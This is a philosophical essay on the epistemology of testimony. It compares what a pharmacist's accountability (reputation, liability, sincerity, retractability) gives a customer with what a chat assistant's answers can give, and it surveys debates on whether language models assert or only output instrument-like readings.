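# Accountability in human testimony and in the statements of AI models

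## Why may we believe what other people, and experts in particular, tell us?

In philosophy, testimony means telling someone that something is so. A witness in court gives testimony, and so does a stranger who gives directions to the station, the writer of a textbook, or a friend who reports last night's score. Nearly everything a person knows about history, medicine or places they have never visited came from testimony, and almost nobody has checked more than a small part of it. The epistemology of testimony is the branch of philosophy that studies what makes such beliefs reasonable. It now also covers large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, because people ask them questions they used to ask one another.

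Suppose a customer has a prescription for one medicine and wants to buy another over the counter. She asks the pharmacist whether she can take the two together, and he says, "Yes, at the usual doses." That evening she asks a chat assistant the same question and gets the same answer, word for word. She doesn't know enough pharmacology to check either answer, so if she takes both medicines she is deferring, which means acting on a claim because of who or what made it, without checking it herself. But the pharmacist has a name, a licence, an employer and a memory of the conversation, and the customer knows where to find him next week. Does any of this give her a better reason to believe him, or does it only give her someone to blame if the answer is wrong?

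### Does a hearer need reasons to trust a speaker?

In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that reports are evidence of facts in the same way that smoke is evidence of fire, to the extent that experience has shown the two going together. Philosophers who follow him are called reductionists. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes them as holding that a hearer may believe a report only if she has positive reasons, not based on other testimony, to think it reliable, and no remaining reason to think it false. On this view, the justification for believing a report comes entirely from perception, memory and inference, and testimony is not a further source of it.

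A global reductionist thinks the hearer needs reasons to believe that testimony in general is reliable, but it is hard to see how anyone could get them. To check what Alice told me, I may need to rely on Bill, and to check Bill I may need Carly, and eventually I will have to rely on Alice again. No one has time to confirm a decent sample of what they have heard about biology or the Middle Ages either. It is also odd to rate testimony in general, since people are excellent sources on what music they like and much worse ones on politics.

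Elizabeth Fricker, a local reductionist, requires only that a hearer have reasons to think this speaker reliable on this subject on this occasion. The customer has such reasons, because she has used the pharmacy for years and pharmacists seldom have a motive to lie about tablets. Critics reply that a three-year-old learning from her parents lacks such reasons, as does a traveller just off the plane who asks a passer-by where his hotel is, yet both seem to learn something. Fricker exempts small children from the requirement. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suspects that they may not need the exemption. A child who hears about the furry cat can usually see the cat, and can see that the speaker sees it too, which gives her early evidence that people talk about what they are in a position to know.

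Unlike Hume, his contemporary Thomas Reid thought that people may trust testimony without first proving it reliable, just as they trust their eyesight. He argued that nature (or God) has given people a disposition to tell the truth, a matching disposition to believe, and some sense of when to be wary. Anti-reductionists in this tradition hold that a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has a reason to doubt it. C. A. J. Coady, the best-known modern defender of this view, added roughly the following argument: if reports did not mostly match the facts, nobody could ever have worked out what the reports meant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists this as the argument from the comprehensibility of testimony.

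The usual objection to Reid's side is that it permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey, whom Marshall interviewed in *on testimony*, imagines a walker who sees an alien drop what looks like a diary in English. She reads in the first sentence that tigers have eaten some of the inhabitants of the author's planet. She has no particular reason to doubt this, but she also has no idea whether aliens are honest, whether their diaries are what we would call novels, or whether their "not" means "not". Believing the sentence seems irrational, which suggests that having no reason to doubt a statement is not enough to justify believing it.

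The two camps nearly agree about an adult at a pharmacy counter, because both let evidence about the speaker determine whether to believe what he says. Goldman gives the example of a passer-by who utters a sophisticated mathematical proposition. Whether you should believe him depends on whether he is a mathematics professor you know or a nine-year-old. The dispute matters when the hearer knows next to nothing about the source.

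### The speaker's guarantee and the speaker's words

So far we have treated the pharmacist like a thermometer with a good record. Some philosophers think this leaves out what is special about being told something. In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Hinchman (2005) imagines a woman who tells a man that it is noon. The man doesn't suspect her watch, but he gives her word no weight as a reason to believe her. She can fairly feel slighted, but not necessarily if he had only overheard her telling someone else. Hinchman explains this by arguing that telling is an invitation to trust. The speaker intends the hearer to gain a reason to believe just by recognising that she is offering him one.

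If a hearer accepts the invitation and someone later challenges him, he may hold the speaker accountable for producing a reason, and if she has none, he can complain that she misled him. Hinchman reserves this complaint for the person she told. Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, similarly describes the speaker as openly taking responsibility for the truth of the statement and thereby making the utterance a reason to believe. Defenders of this position, known as the assurance view, argue that an assurance differs in kind from evidence because it can't be given by accident, whereas a fingerprint you accidentally leave in an ice cream shop still shows that you were there.

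Lackey's reply is an eavesdropper. Your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn, unnoticed, overhears. She knows as much about your friend as you do and is just as good at judging speakers. You received an assurance and she did not. Is your belief any better founded than hers? It is hard to see how. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a further worry, that the assurance view credits hearers with thoughts about other people's thoughts about their thoughts, which young children do not have, although they plainly learn from their parents.)

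If the shop turns out to be shut, though, you can complain to your friend, and Evelyn can't, or not with the same right. So the eavesdropper case seems to count against the assurance view as an account of why testimony is believable, but not as an account of what speakers owe the people they address. The guarantee may still supply evidence indirectly, because a speaker who expects to answer for a claim has a motive to check it first, and anyone who knows this, including Evelyn, can take it into account.

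Lackey goes further and argues that a hearer can gain knowledge from a speaker who lacks it. She describes a schoolteacher, a devout creationist, who rejects evolutionary theory but prepares her biology lessons conscientiously and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her, and it is natural to say that they now know it, though she neither knows nor believes it. Lackey uses the case to argue against the traditional view that testimony works like a bucket brigade, in which speakers can pass on only the knowledge they have. She concludes that "we learn from one another's words", and that the statement, rather than the speaker's belief, must be reliable.

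If Lackey is right, a pharmacist who privately thinks interaction warnings are overblown can still inform his customer by faithfully reporting what the reference work lists. That weakens the case for requiring speakers to be sincere, but it does not mean that a true statement from any source will do. The teacher's words are reliable because she did the reading and chose to report it accurately. Lackey also requires the hearer to have positive reasons to trust the source, and the source to deserve that trust. In another of her examples, a trustworthy friend wrongly recommends someone as an authority on wild birds, and that person, out of wishful thinking, says something about albatrosses that happens to be true. Lackey argues that the hearer's belief is unjustified, despite excellent reasons for trusting the speaker.

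All of these accounts concern assertion, the act of presenting a claim as true. A speaker who asserts a claim normally becomes answerable for it. Whether a model asserts anything is a separate question.

### The layperson's problem with experts

A hearer is worse placed to check what an expert such as a pharmacist says than what a friend says about an ice cream shop the friend has seen. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, describes a layperson who has not done the inquiry behind a claim, could not do it, cannot assess the evidence it produced, and might not even understand that evidence. He argues that she can still believe the claim rationally if she has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for it. Her reasons concern the expert and add nothing to the case for the claim itself.

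Experts also rely on one another's word. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, for which the collaboration measured some 300,000 events to isolate 47 that involved charmed particles. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the article was reached. A person who tried to think everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Fricker agrees, although she is a reductionist. *Introduction: Puzzles Concerning Epistemic Autonomy* quotes her as saying that a being like us who tried it would be "either paranoid, or severely cognitively lacking, or deeply rationally incoherent".

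Hardwig concludes that a layperson cannot rationally refuse to defer to someone she accepts as an expert, with one important class of exceptions. She may object that the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, won't admit a mistake for fear of losing face, or is covering for colleagues. These objections matter less among experts, who can test the argument itself and ignore the speaker's motives. A layperson can examine only the speaker, so the circumstances in which the expert speaks matter a great deal to her.

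When experts disagree, Hardwig grants that she may be stuck. Goldman is somewhat more hopeful, and lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose between two rivals:

- The arguments they give. She can seldom judge these directly, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections standing. Speed and polish are weak signs, because people can train for them.
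- Agreement from other experts.
- Appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, which include degrees, licences and other credentials.
- Interests and biases. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those that drug companies had sponsored.
- Track records, meaning checked tallies of how often each expert was right on questions of a stated kind.

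Agreement is easy to overrate, and Goldman shows why with a little probability theory. Let H be the claim that the two medicines are safe together. The force of one expert X's belief in H is the ratio

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).

A second expert, Y, who also believes H, multiplies that by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

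If Y believes whatever X believes, both of these probabilities are 1, so the factor is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if Y follows X only 80% of the time, provided Y is as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right. Suppose a pharmacist is four times as likely to call a pair of medicines safe when they are safe as when they are not. If the pharmacist calls them safe, a customer who began at even odds should move to 4 to 1. Her odds should rise to 16 to 1 if a second, equally reliable pharmacist looks the matter up independently and agrees, but stay at 4 to 1 if a colleague only repeats the first pharmacist's answer.

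Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five sources of evidence. He argues that someone ignorant of a field can still assess an expert's record in it, because claims a novice cannot check at one time may become checkable later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. Similarly, a patient can see whether a treatment worked. But the record can be hard to get, because a juror cannot leave the courtroom to compile one on each expert witness, and the customer cannot compile one at the counter. In practice she relies on the licence, and on seeing no motive for him to mislead her.

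Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that much the same cognitive biases affect both. This is a serious objection to trusting experts' forecasts and hard diagnoses. It has less force when an expert reports what others have already established, as the pharmacist usually does.

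### Four accountability features and three things they do

Goldman's list covers only what the hearer can go on. A human speaker is also exposed to consequences, and the hearer can come back afterwards. Four features of human testimony matter here, and together they are its accountability features:

- Reputation is what others believe about a speaker's reliability. It attaches to that speaker over time and affects how people treat him.
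- Liability is exposure to legal penalties or damages for a false or careless statement.
- Sincerity is saying what one believes, and intending to.
- Retractability is the speaker's ability to withdraw a claim, so that he no longer stands behind it and hearers should no longer rely on it. It goes with commitment, the obligation an asserter takes on to defend a claim or withdraw it when someone challenges it.

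Any of these may give the speaker a reason to be careful (incentive), give the hearer grounds to believe (evidence), or give the hearer a right to complain (standing). One can be present without the others. Evelyn has evidence but no standing. A penalty the hearer doesn't know about may make the speaker careful without giving her any reason to trust him. And someone misled by a dishonest speaker with no money has a right to complain, though that right gave the speaker little incentive to be honest.

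*El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) draws on the philosopher Paul Faulkner's account of trust to explain why the pharmacist's reputation motivates him. Hearers expect honesty because they depend on the speaker, and a speaker who lets them down faces social sanction. He loses his credibility and, with it, the other benefits of being trusted, which for the pharmacist include future customers. His twenty years in the same shop are also some evidence that he is reliable, but only to the extent that mistakes come to light, and a customer who feels queasy for two days may never connect it with what he told her. Reputation alone also gives her little standing, since she can warn the neighbours but nobody owes her anything as a result.

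Liability is much stronger when a customer asks a pharmacist whether two drugs interact. If his careless answer injures her, she may be able to sue, and she can complain to the body that licenses him. That prospect makes him more careful, and if she knows about it, she has some reason to think he was careful. But fear of a lawsuit doesn't always lead to a better answer. He can protect himself by checking the interaction or by telling everyone to ask their doctor, and the second takes less effort.

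Sincerity works mainly as evidence. If the pharmacist says what he believes, his answer reveals his belief, which reflects years of training. The creationist teacher shows that words can be reliable even when the speaker doesn't believe them, but most speakers aren't working from a textbook, so the hearer relies in large part on their honesty. Sincerity also affects how serious the hearer's complaint is, since "you lied to me" is a graver charge than "you were wrong". It works as an incentive only through conscience and the fear of being caught.

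The pharmacist can also retract his answer. If he looks the combination up again and finds a warning he had missed, he can telephone her. Because he could do that, his silence over the following week is a little extra evidence that the answer still stands. Having to take back advice is embarrassing, which gives him a reason to check before giving it. She can also go back and ask him why he said yes, and he then owes her either a reason or a withdrawal. All of this depends on the ordinary facts that he is the same man next week, that he remembers the conversation or kept a note of it, and that they can find each other.

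### How a company makes a model and offers it to users

Here, "model" means a large language model used in a chat assistant or in an agent, a system that also carries out tasks such as browsing the web. The model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, determine how it continues a given text. In pre-training, engineers run the model on an enormous body of text and gradually adjust the parameters so that it predicts each next fragment better. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that the parameters thereby come to store a vast amount of information about the world, which users can draw out by asking questions.

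Engineers then train the model further, first on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, people, other models or automatic checks score the model's outputs, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. High-scoring answers are often true, but a false answer can also score highly when the grader cannot tell whether it is true.

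The company periodically releases new versions and withdraws old ones, sometimes under much the same product name, so the assistant a customer consults in spring may run on different parameters by autumn. The same parameters serve many conversations at once, and a conversation does not ordinarily change them. The model computes each reply from the text of the conversation and any instructions, web pages or saved notes the software adds, usually with an element of chance, so two people who type the same question can get different answers. Marchal and colleagues describe the memory of current models as limited and expect it to improve. Some assistants already keep notes on a user and feed them into later conversations.

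The provider is the company that trains a model or offers it to users. These can be different companies, as when a pharmacy chain puts its own name on an assistant that runs on another firm's model. A provider has staff, money, an address and a legal identity. It decides how the model is trained, writes its instructions and chooses when to withdraw a version, but its employees do not write the individual replies. When the customer read "Yes, at the usual doses", probably nobody at the provider had seen that sentence.

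## Is a model's statement testimony or the output of an instrument?

When the pharmacist says "Yes, at the usual doses", he is telling the customer something. When she reads 38.5 on a thermometer, nobody is telling her anything, and she infers that she has a fever from what she knows about thermometers. The chat assistant's reply looks like the pharmacist's, but it may be more like the thermometer reading because of how a model computes it. Which of the two it is affects what she may conclude from the reply and whether anyone has wronged her if it is false. Philosophers have mostly approached the question by asking whether a model can assert anything, because testimony ordinarily consists of assertions.

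### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that it can't. Their argument has four steps:

1. To assert something is to act, and whoever asserts a claim takes on responsibility for justifying it.
2. Machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do.
3. So machines cannot assert, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. So a machine's output, taken by itself, gives nobody a reason to believe or do anything. It can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for it.

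The first premise comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom. He holds that a person who makes a claim commits herself to defending it with reasons and to whatever follows from it. If she says that a wire is pure copper, she should accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. A claim can also commit the speaker to acting. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who confidently announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and run. The child has said the sentence without understanding what it commits a speaker to.

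The second premise is close to a consensus in AI ethics, though people accept it for different reasons. Sparrow and Flenady's reasons are unusual. They think responsibility makes sense only for something that could feel remorse and that others could punish. They also think we tell remorse from mere irritation by faces and tones of voice, so it is unclear what it would mean to say that something resembling a filing cabinet felt remorse. They admit that this reasoning is controversial, but add that their argument needs only the premise, whatever a reader's reasons for accepting it.

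The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth is harder to accept. Sparrow and Flenady say that a machine's output is "evidentially worthless" unless a human being vouches for it, meaning that she accepts responsibility for it. They think hardly anyone has noticed this because someone has almost always vouched for the machine already, so we think we are relying on the machine when we are relying on that person. But the person who vouches often cannot check the individual outputs. If someone challenges her and she replies that the machine said so, she has offered an excuse, not a justification. This is the testimony gap, and they think a community can hide it by agreeing on who may vouch for what, but can never close it.

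### Brandom's parrot

An output that nobody vouches for can still be useful evidence, as one of Brandom's own examples, which Sparrow and Flenady use, suggests. A trainer teaches a parrot to squawk "Rawk! That is red!" reliably at red things. Anyone who knows about this reliable link may infer from a squawk that there is something red in front of the parrot, just as they may infer something about the light from the state of a photocell.

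A hearer is entitled to infer less from the parrot's squawk than from a person's report. The parrot doesn't know that red things are coloured or that a red thing isn't green, and it can't defend its squawk. When a human observer says "That is red", the hearer can accept the claim and reason from it, and if someone disputes it, she can ask him for his grounds. With the parrot, she can reason only from the fact that it squawked and what she knows about how its squawks correlate with colours.

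Sparrow and Flenady think that AI outputs are like the squawks and have no conceptual content. But they allow that a person may watch a machine over time, conclude that it tracks something, and form beliefs on that basis, as long as she takes responsibility for doing so. That concession greatly weakens the charge that the outputs are "worthless". A smoke alarm that goes off in an abandoned house is still evidence of smoke, though nobody vouches for it. They could reply that the customer hasn't watched the model over time and is relying on what other people say about it, which is human testimony. That's true, but she relies on other people's word about her thermometer too. The argument does support the narrower claim that a model's output never comes with a speaker who owes her a defence of it, which affects her right to complain much more than it affects her evidence.

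Sparrow and Flenady point out that ChatGPT could report that red things are coloured but could not stop at a red light, or be responsible for failing to stop. This contrast between saying and doing is weaker now that models run inside agents that act on their outputs, for instance by cancelling an order after the model generates a statement that the item is out of stock. The point about responsibility, however, doesn't depend on what the model can do.

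### Sanctions, and the person to whom one owes the truth

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two conditions for being able to assert. First, the entity's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that their job is to represent how things are. Second, the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. The second condition comes from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms.

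Butlin and Viebahn conclude that a model with only pre-training fails the first condition, because its function is to continue text, whether that text is a horoscope or a drug leaflet. A model fine-tuned (trained further) for correctness, or for "groundedness" (roughly, keeping to what the sources support), may meet the first condition but still fails the second. Löhr quotes their reasons in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*. Sanctions for asserting may require that hearers keep track of a speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn considered two chatbots, Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow. Users could lower either chatbot's credibility rating and feed the rating back to it, but losing credibility can't be bad for a system that has no interests of its own, since nothing can.

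The pharmacist meets all three requirements. Reinforcement learning gives a model something like the second, since low scores change what it will output later, but this is more like recalibrating a set of scales than punishing someone. So the verdict depends on whether a model has interests. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne look for a middle position and class chatbots as "proto-assertors". Even if the verdict is right, the customer can't use it to decide what to believe. The threat of sanctions matters to her mainly because it makes speakers careful, and if something else makes a model's statements accurate, she loses little evidence when the threat is missing.

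Butlin and Viebahn also discuss proxy assertions, which an AI system generates on behalf of a human who is the real asserter. When an assistant on a pharmacy chain's website tells a customer that her medicines are safe to take together, the chain may therefore be the one making the assertion. Löhr reports that most philosophers who have worked on chatbots and speech take some version of this view. One of them, Philip Nickel, calls it absurd to hold a computer system accountable for an assertion.

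Löhr thinks the proxy view fails because speech creates directed responsibilities, which a speaker owes to a particular person. Someone who assures a friend that the bank opens on Sundays owes the friend the truth of this, and the friend can hold her to it in a way that other people normally can't. Löhr imagines a future assistant, Alexa 2.0, that keeps learning about its owner after she buys it. If she orders chocolate through it and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology, because Alexa only passed on the order. But if Alexa wrongly tells her that the sun is shining, or fails to turn on the oven at six so that she comes home to cold food, Löhr thinks she can't reasonably complain to Amazon. Nobody there controlled or predicted the mistake, and the company can fairly say that the device still has to learn. This leaves nobody who owes her anything, even though it seems that somebody does.

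Löhr concludes that we must either broaden our notion of responsibility so that the chatbot itself can bear it, or accept that the chatbot isn't really speaking, which leaves us with no language for what it does. He prefers to broaden the notion.

It isn't clear that we have to do either. The excuse about learning fits a device that retrains itself in its owner's home. Current models ordinarily don't, and their provider decided how to train them and when to release them. The provider may not have foreseen this particular false sentence, but it certainly foresaw that there would be some. The second option is also milder than Löhr suggests, because people already talk about a printer "saying" the ink is low without supposing that it owes them the truth. And if we did extend responsibility to the assistant, the customer could complain to it as well, but it's hard to see what she could get from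 it.

### Imitations of telling

In *Real and Fake Testimony* (2023), Fricker accepts something like Löhr's second option. She starts from one person telling another something face to face. She counts letters, broadcasts and even anonymous web pages as extensions of this, because they still originate with a human being. But she calls the output of Alexa, a satnav or ChatGPT "fake testimony", because it achieves its makers' purpose by mimicking an intentional act of communication.

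Fricker's earlier discussion of automated announcements, quoted in Freiman's *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (2024), suggests that a hearer need not learn any less from fake testimony. A passenger who discovers that a machine is announcing the train times still has the same basis for believing them. But the comparison is too favourable to chat assistants, because somebody at the railway decided what the system would announce and when, whereas probably nobody decided that an assistant would say "Yes, at the usual doses".

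Freiman and Boaz Miller asked why a message on an airport loudspeaker should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, given that passengers get knowledge from both in the same way. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, replies that passengers get knowledge from the two in different ways. His argument draws on Paul Grice's account of conversation as a joint undertaking, in which speakers try to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. A cooperative speaker has what Almotahari calls discursive respect for the hearer, meaning that she gives the hearer's purpose its proper weight in deciding what to say, and then acts on that decision.

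Almotahari argues that this kind of respect demands respect in return, because otherwise one party is mooching off the other. If you ask a lost-looking stranger at a station whether he needs help, and then, as he starts to explain, say you were only curious and wish him luck, you have treated him badly. But if you close the browser tab while a model is halfway through its reply, you owe it nothing. Almotahari infers that the model had no discursive respect for you, since otherwise you would have owed it some. Without that respect it can't speak cooperatively, and he holds that only something capable of cooperative speech can assert.

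What we owe a model seems a shaky basis for inferring what it is like. Almotahari suggests that we owe models no discursive respect because disrespect cannot harm them. On that view, a model could take a user's purpose fully into account in every reply and still be owed no respect. He would probably answer that such a disposition isn't respect, since respect by its nature entitles whoever has it to respect in return. That may be right, but it turns the argument into one about the moral status of models and doesn't answer the customer's question about her medicines. Almotahari grants that an accurate model can transmit knowledge, roughly as a reliable clock or a macaque's signals do. He also denies that very young children assert in his technical sense, although their parents learn things from them every day.

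Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless, a claim that *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* defends more recently. According to the theories of meaning he surveys, words have meaning because speakers intend to communicate something, follow conventions they could have broken, or stand in the right causal relations to what they talk about. He thinks chatbots meet none of these conditions. Anyone can still learn from Siri that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou.

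Mallory proposes that users are playing a game of make-believe. They treat the output as a prop, much as a child treats a doll, and imagine that a character has answered them. People can learn about the real world through some games of this sort. If someone tells you that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you can work out where the town is by imagining Italy as a boot. He thinks we do something similar when we "ask" a pocket calculator for a sum. Mallory also uses the theory to defend the secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote an early chatbot called ELIZA as a parody of a psychotherapist. She asked Weizenbaum to leave the room while she typed to it, and he took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory compares her to a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

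This explains well how a sane person can chat with a machine, but it doesn't tell her when to believe it. A Ouija board supports the same sort of game, though its messages are produced differently from Siri's. Mallory accepts this and leaves the reliability of particular systems to others. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) discusses a similar proposal by Ruyant, who thinks it applies only to the extent that training involves no direct input from the world. The paper also observes that the same words can be correct in the game and false about the world. Someone deciding whether to swallow two tablets needs to know whether the words are true of the world.

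### Is a reliable statement enough?

Other philosophers think a source can testify without having intentions or responsibility. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, reports Christopher Green's argument that machines can testify. Green argues that a belief someone gets from a machine's statement can have the same content as one she gets from a person, and the same claim to be knowledge. She also uses the same abilities to form it and has the same experience. Green concludes that we don't need a separate category for beliefs that come from machines.

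In Lackey's example, a creationist teacher's pupils learn from her what she doesn't believe. This suggests a similar argument about models. If the reliability of the statement is what matters, a hearer can learn from a model's statements on a subject when they are reliable and the hearer has good reasons to think so. Lackey doesn't draw this conclusion. As Freiman explains, Lackey's definition of testimony covers any act of communication that a hearer reasonably takes to convey information, whether or not the speaker meant it to, but she restricts testimony to persons, who have intentions, desires and motives.

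If the speaker's beliefs don't matter, one possible reason to keep the restriction is that we understand why the teacher is reliable: she stuck to good sources. With a model we need some other explanation or a good record, and the customer at her screen may have neither. But this is a demand for evidence, and in principle a model could meet it.

Freiman resists Green's conclusion, because he thinks it would credit machines with intentions and make them fit objects of trust and blame. He prefers a separate category, AI-testimony. A person gains knowledge by AI-testimony if

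- the output states a proposition, or lets her infer one
- an AI generated the output, and an algorithm delivered it with no other human being directly involved
- she experiences it in much the same way as she would a person's testimony
- the proposition is true.

A defibrillator that plays the recorded words "Attach the sticky pads to the patient's skin" doesn't qualify, because a person composed the message in advance. A phone that reads out a text from Freiman's brother doesn't qualify either. But a health chatbot qualifies if it looks up how many vaccine doses people have received and puts the figure in a sentence.

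This definition of knowledge is too broad. A chatbot that guessed at random would satisfy all four conditions whenever it guessed right, but we wouldn't say that its users knew the answer. The definition also needs a condition about the reliability of the source or the hearer's reasons for trusting it. The third condition doesn't provide this. Freiman notes that some chatbots display their text slowly, as if someone were typing, which makes them seem more human but doesn't make them more accurate.

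Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects more generally that inventing categories does little to answer the questions we have, such as when to defer to a model. He would reserve the word "testimony" for people but reason about a model as if it were a human testifier, the way scientists reason by analogy from one system to another. This seems sensible as long as one keeps a careful list of where the analogy fails.

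*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues instead from how people already treat AI statements. When an AI system reports that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, we may check the date or look for corroboration, but we don't dismiss the report just because a machine produced it. The paper concludes that this is "trust in testimony, not mere data-collection". But people also check one thermometer against another and trust some brands more than others, so the practice fits the instrument view about equally well.

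Löschke (2025) argues in *Credible LLMs* that reliability is not enough once people use a model as an adviser. Relying on something means building it into your plans, he says, but advice is supposed to give you reasons. He distinguishes a trustworthy adviser, who is reliable and has goodwill, from a credible one, who knows the field and is truthful. In his view, AI systems lack goodwill because they don't care about anything. The two kinds of adviser may give different advice. A pharmacist concerned with a customer's overall good might try to talk her out of treating herself, while one who aims only to be credible would tell her what is known about combining the products she wants to take.

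Löschke would still ask AI systems in general to be trustworthy, in the adjusted sense of conforming to ethical values, but he thinks credibility is a better standard for a model that acts as an expert. He replaces truthfulness with three requirements. The model must not nudge people towards a course of action, tell them what they want to hear, or feign expertise. To meet the third requirement, it has to make clear where its competence ends and where reliable information is missing.

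An advantage of these requirements is that someone could test whether a model meets them without first deciding whether it has beliefs. But it's not obvious that they require more than reliability. A model that flatters people or bluffs outside its field is unreliable in those cases, so Löschke may only have spelled out what an adviser has to be reliable at. He also recommends that people weigh a model's advice along with their other evidence and not let it replace that evidence. This makes hardly any difference to a customer who knows nothing else about the two medicines.

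### Human sources with little accountability

If we could reasonably believe only the sources we can hold to account, we would have to give up much of what we learn from other people.

Suppose you ask a stranger the way to the station. You don't know his name, you won't see him again, and you could hardly sue him over a wrong turning. It is still usually sensible to follow his directions, because he probably knows the area, has no reason to lie, and would most likely tell you if he didn't know. Your grounds for trusting him are almost entirely his honesty and local knowledge, rather than his reputation or liability. Sparrow and Flenady could say that he is nevertheless responsible for what he tells you. He is, but his responsibility adds little to your evidence because nobody will ever hold him to it. You trust him because you know that people generally learn their way around the places where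 they live and don't often mislead travellers deliberately. A model is not on a par with the stranger, because nobody has comparable background knowledge about a particular model until someone gathers it.

An anonymous encyclopedia article is closer to the model's case. The reader can't check the writers' credentials because she doesn't know who they are. She relies on what she knows about the encyclopedia, for example that it lists its sources, that other people can correct it, and that it has been right when she has checked. Fricker would still count the article as testimony, since people wrote it and presumably thought their sentences were true. But the reader can't use that fact to tell the true sentences from the false ones. Suppose the editors secretly replaced half of the articles with a model's outputs, put them through the same checks, and ended up with the same rate and kinds of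 error. She might feel deceived if she found out, with some justification, but her evidence about any given sentence would be roughly as good as before.

A dead author can't be embarrassed, pay damages or issue a correction. If she wrote a handbook of poisons, she was at least answerable when she wrote it, which is enough for Butlin and Viebahn's sanction condition if we apply it at the time of writing. A private diary is a harder case. Freiman borrows Lackey's example of Sylvia Plath's diaries, which were published after her death. Plath didn't directly intend anyone to read them, so it's hard to see to whom she could have given an assurance, yet readers learn about her life from them. Readers also lose a safeguard when nobody can retract a claim. If researchers have since found that one of the handbook's antidotes is dangerous, a reader won't learn this from the book and has to think of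 checking its date.

So a person can reasonably believe a source that she can't hold accountable. In all of these cases, though, the words express a view that somebody once formed, whereas perhaps nobody ever thought that the customer's two medicines were safe together. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* describes a model trained on text as inheriting "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". People who were accountable for their words wrote many of the leaflets and textbooks in the training text. But the paper predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of such writing more consistently than it preserves who said what, where a claim came from, or what would count against it. A reply might, for example, keep a leaflet's confident tone but leave out its exception for people with kidney disease.

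Freiman rejects the idea that a model's reply is the joint testimony of everyone whose writing went into the training text, because those writers did not intend to testify to what the model now outputs.

### New claims and the instrument view

The alternative is to treat the reply as an instrument reading. Freiman surveys several accounts of how people gain knowledge from instruments. Ernest Sosa holds that an instrument is reliable insofar as it would tend to give correct answers to the questions we can put to it, and that our grounds for trusting it grow as we use it. Alan Millar's example is a fuel gauge. The amount of fuel causes the needle to stand at half, and the driver has learned to recognise what the needle indicates. Freiman objects that such accounts examine the device and the user's perception of it, but barely address claims made in ordinary language.

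An instrument's output can be in words, and it can be new, so neither feature alone rules out treating a model's statement as the output of an instrument. A train station's system may make announcements by filling in the origin, the platform and the number of minutes, and passengers can treat it as a gauge that uses words. A calculator can multiply two twelve-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before, and we believe the result because we have good reason to think that the calculator follows the same procedure for every pair.

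A model's statement is harder to treat as an instrument reading when the claim is new, phrased in open-ended language, and unlike anything the system has been tested on. Suppose the customer asks about combining a herbal tea with a medicine that came on the market last month. A fuel gauge measures one quantity on one scale, but the model could have produced countless other sentences, and its reply doesn't vary with any single quantity in the world.

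A natural way to repair the instrument view is to look for a correlation between the model's sentences and the truth. Testers can ask the model many questions about drug interactions and count how often its replies are true. But they must then read the replies as claims with ordinary English meanings. Sparrow and Flenady deny that the replies have such meanings, and Mallory allows them only within the game. The repaired view also closely resembles Hume's view of human testimony, which rests on observed correlations too. For a reductionist, then, the choice between testimony and instrument makes little difference to what the customer may believe. It matters more to an anti-reductionist, who lets hearers believe people without such checks and has to decide whether hearers may believe models without them too. Lackey's alien diary is a reason to think they may not.

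Even with the repair, we have to decide which questions to count. Suppose testers ask a model 1,000 questions. It answers 98% of the 900 about familiar medicines correctly and 60% of the 100 about new ones, so it is right about 94% of the time overall. A customer who asks about a new medicine and relies on the overall figure will put the chance of error at about 6%, when for questions like hers it is 40%. If the testers asked nothing about new medicines, the test results give her no error rate to use.

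The pharmacist may never have been asked about the herbal tea either. The customer can still reasonably take his word, because she expects him to notice that the question is new to him and look it up or admit that he doesn't know, and because he risks his licence and his customers if he bluffs. Some simple instruments also show their limits in a crude way, such as a thermometer whose scale stops at 42 degrees. But a model can answer a question beyond its competence as fluently as an easy one. So on the instrument view, the customer has a reason to believe a new claim only if someone has shown that the model's accuracy carries over to questions like hers, or that the model reliably flags the ones where it doesn't.

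## Does a model have a reputation to lose?

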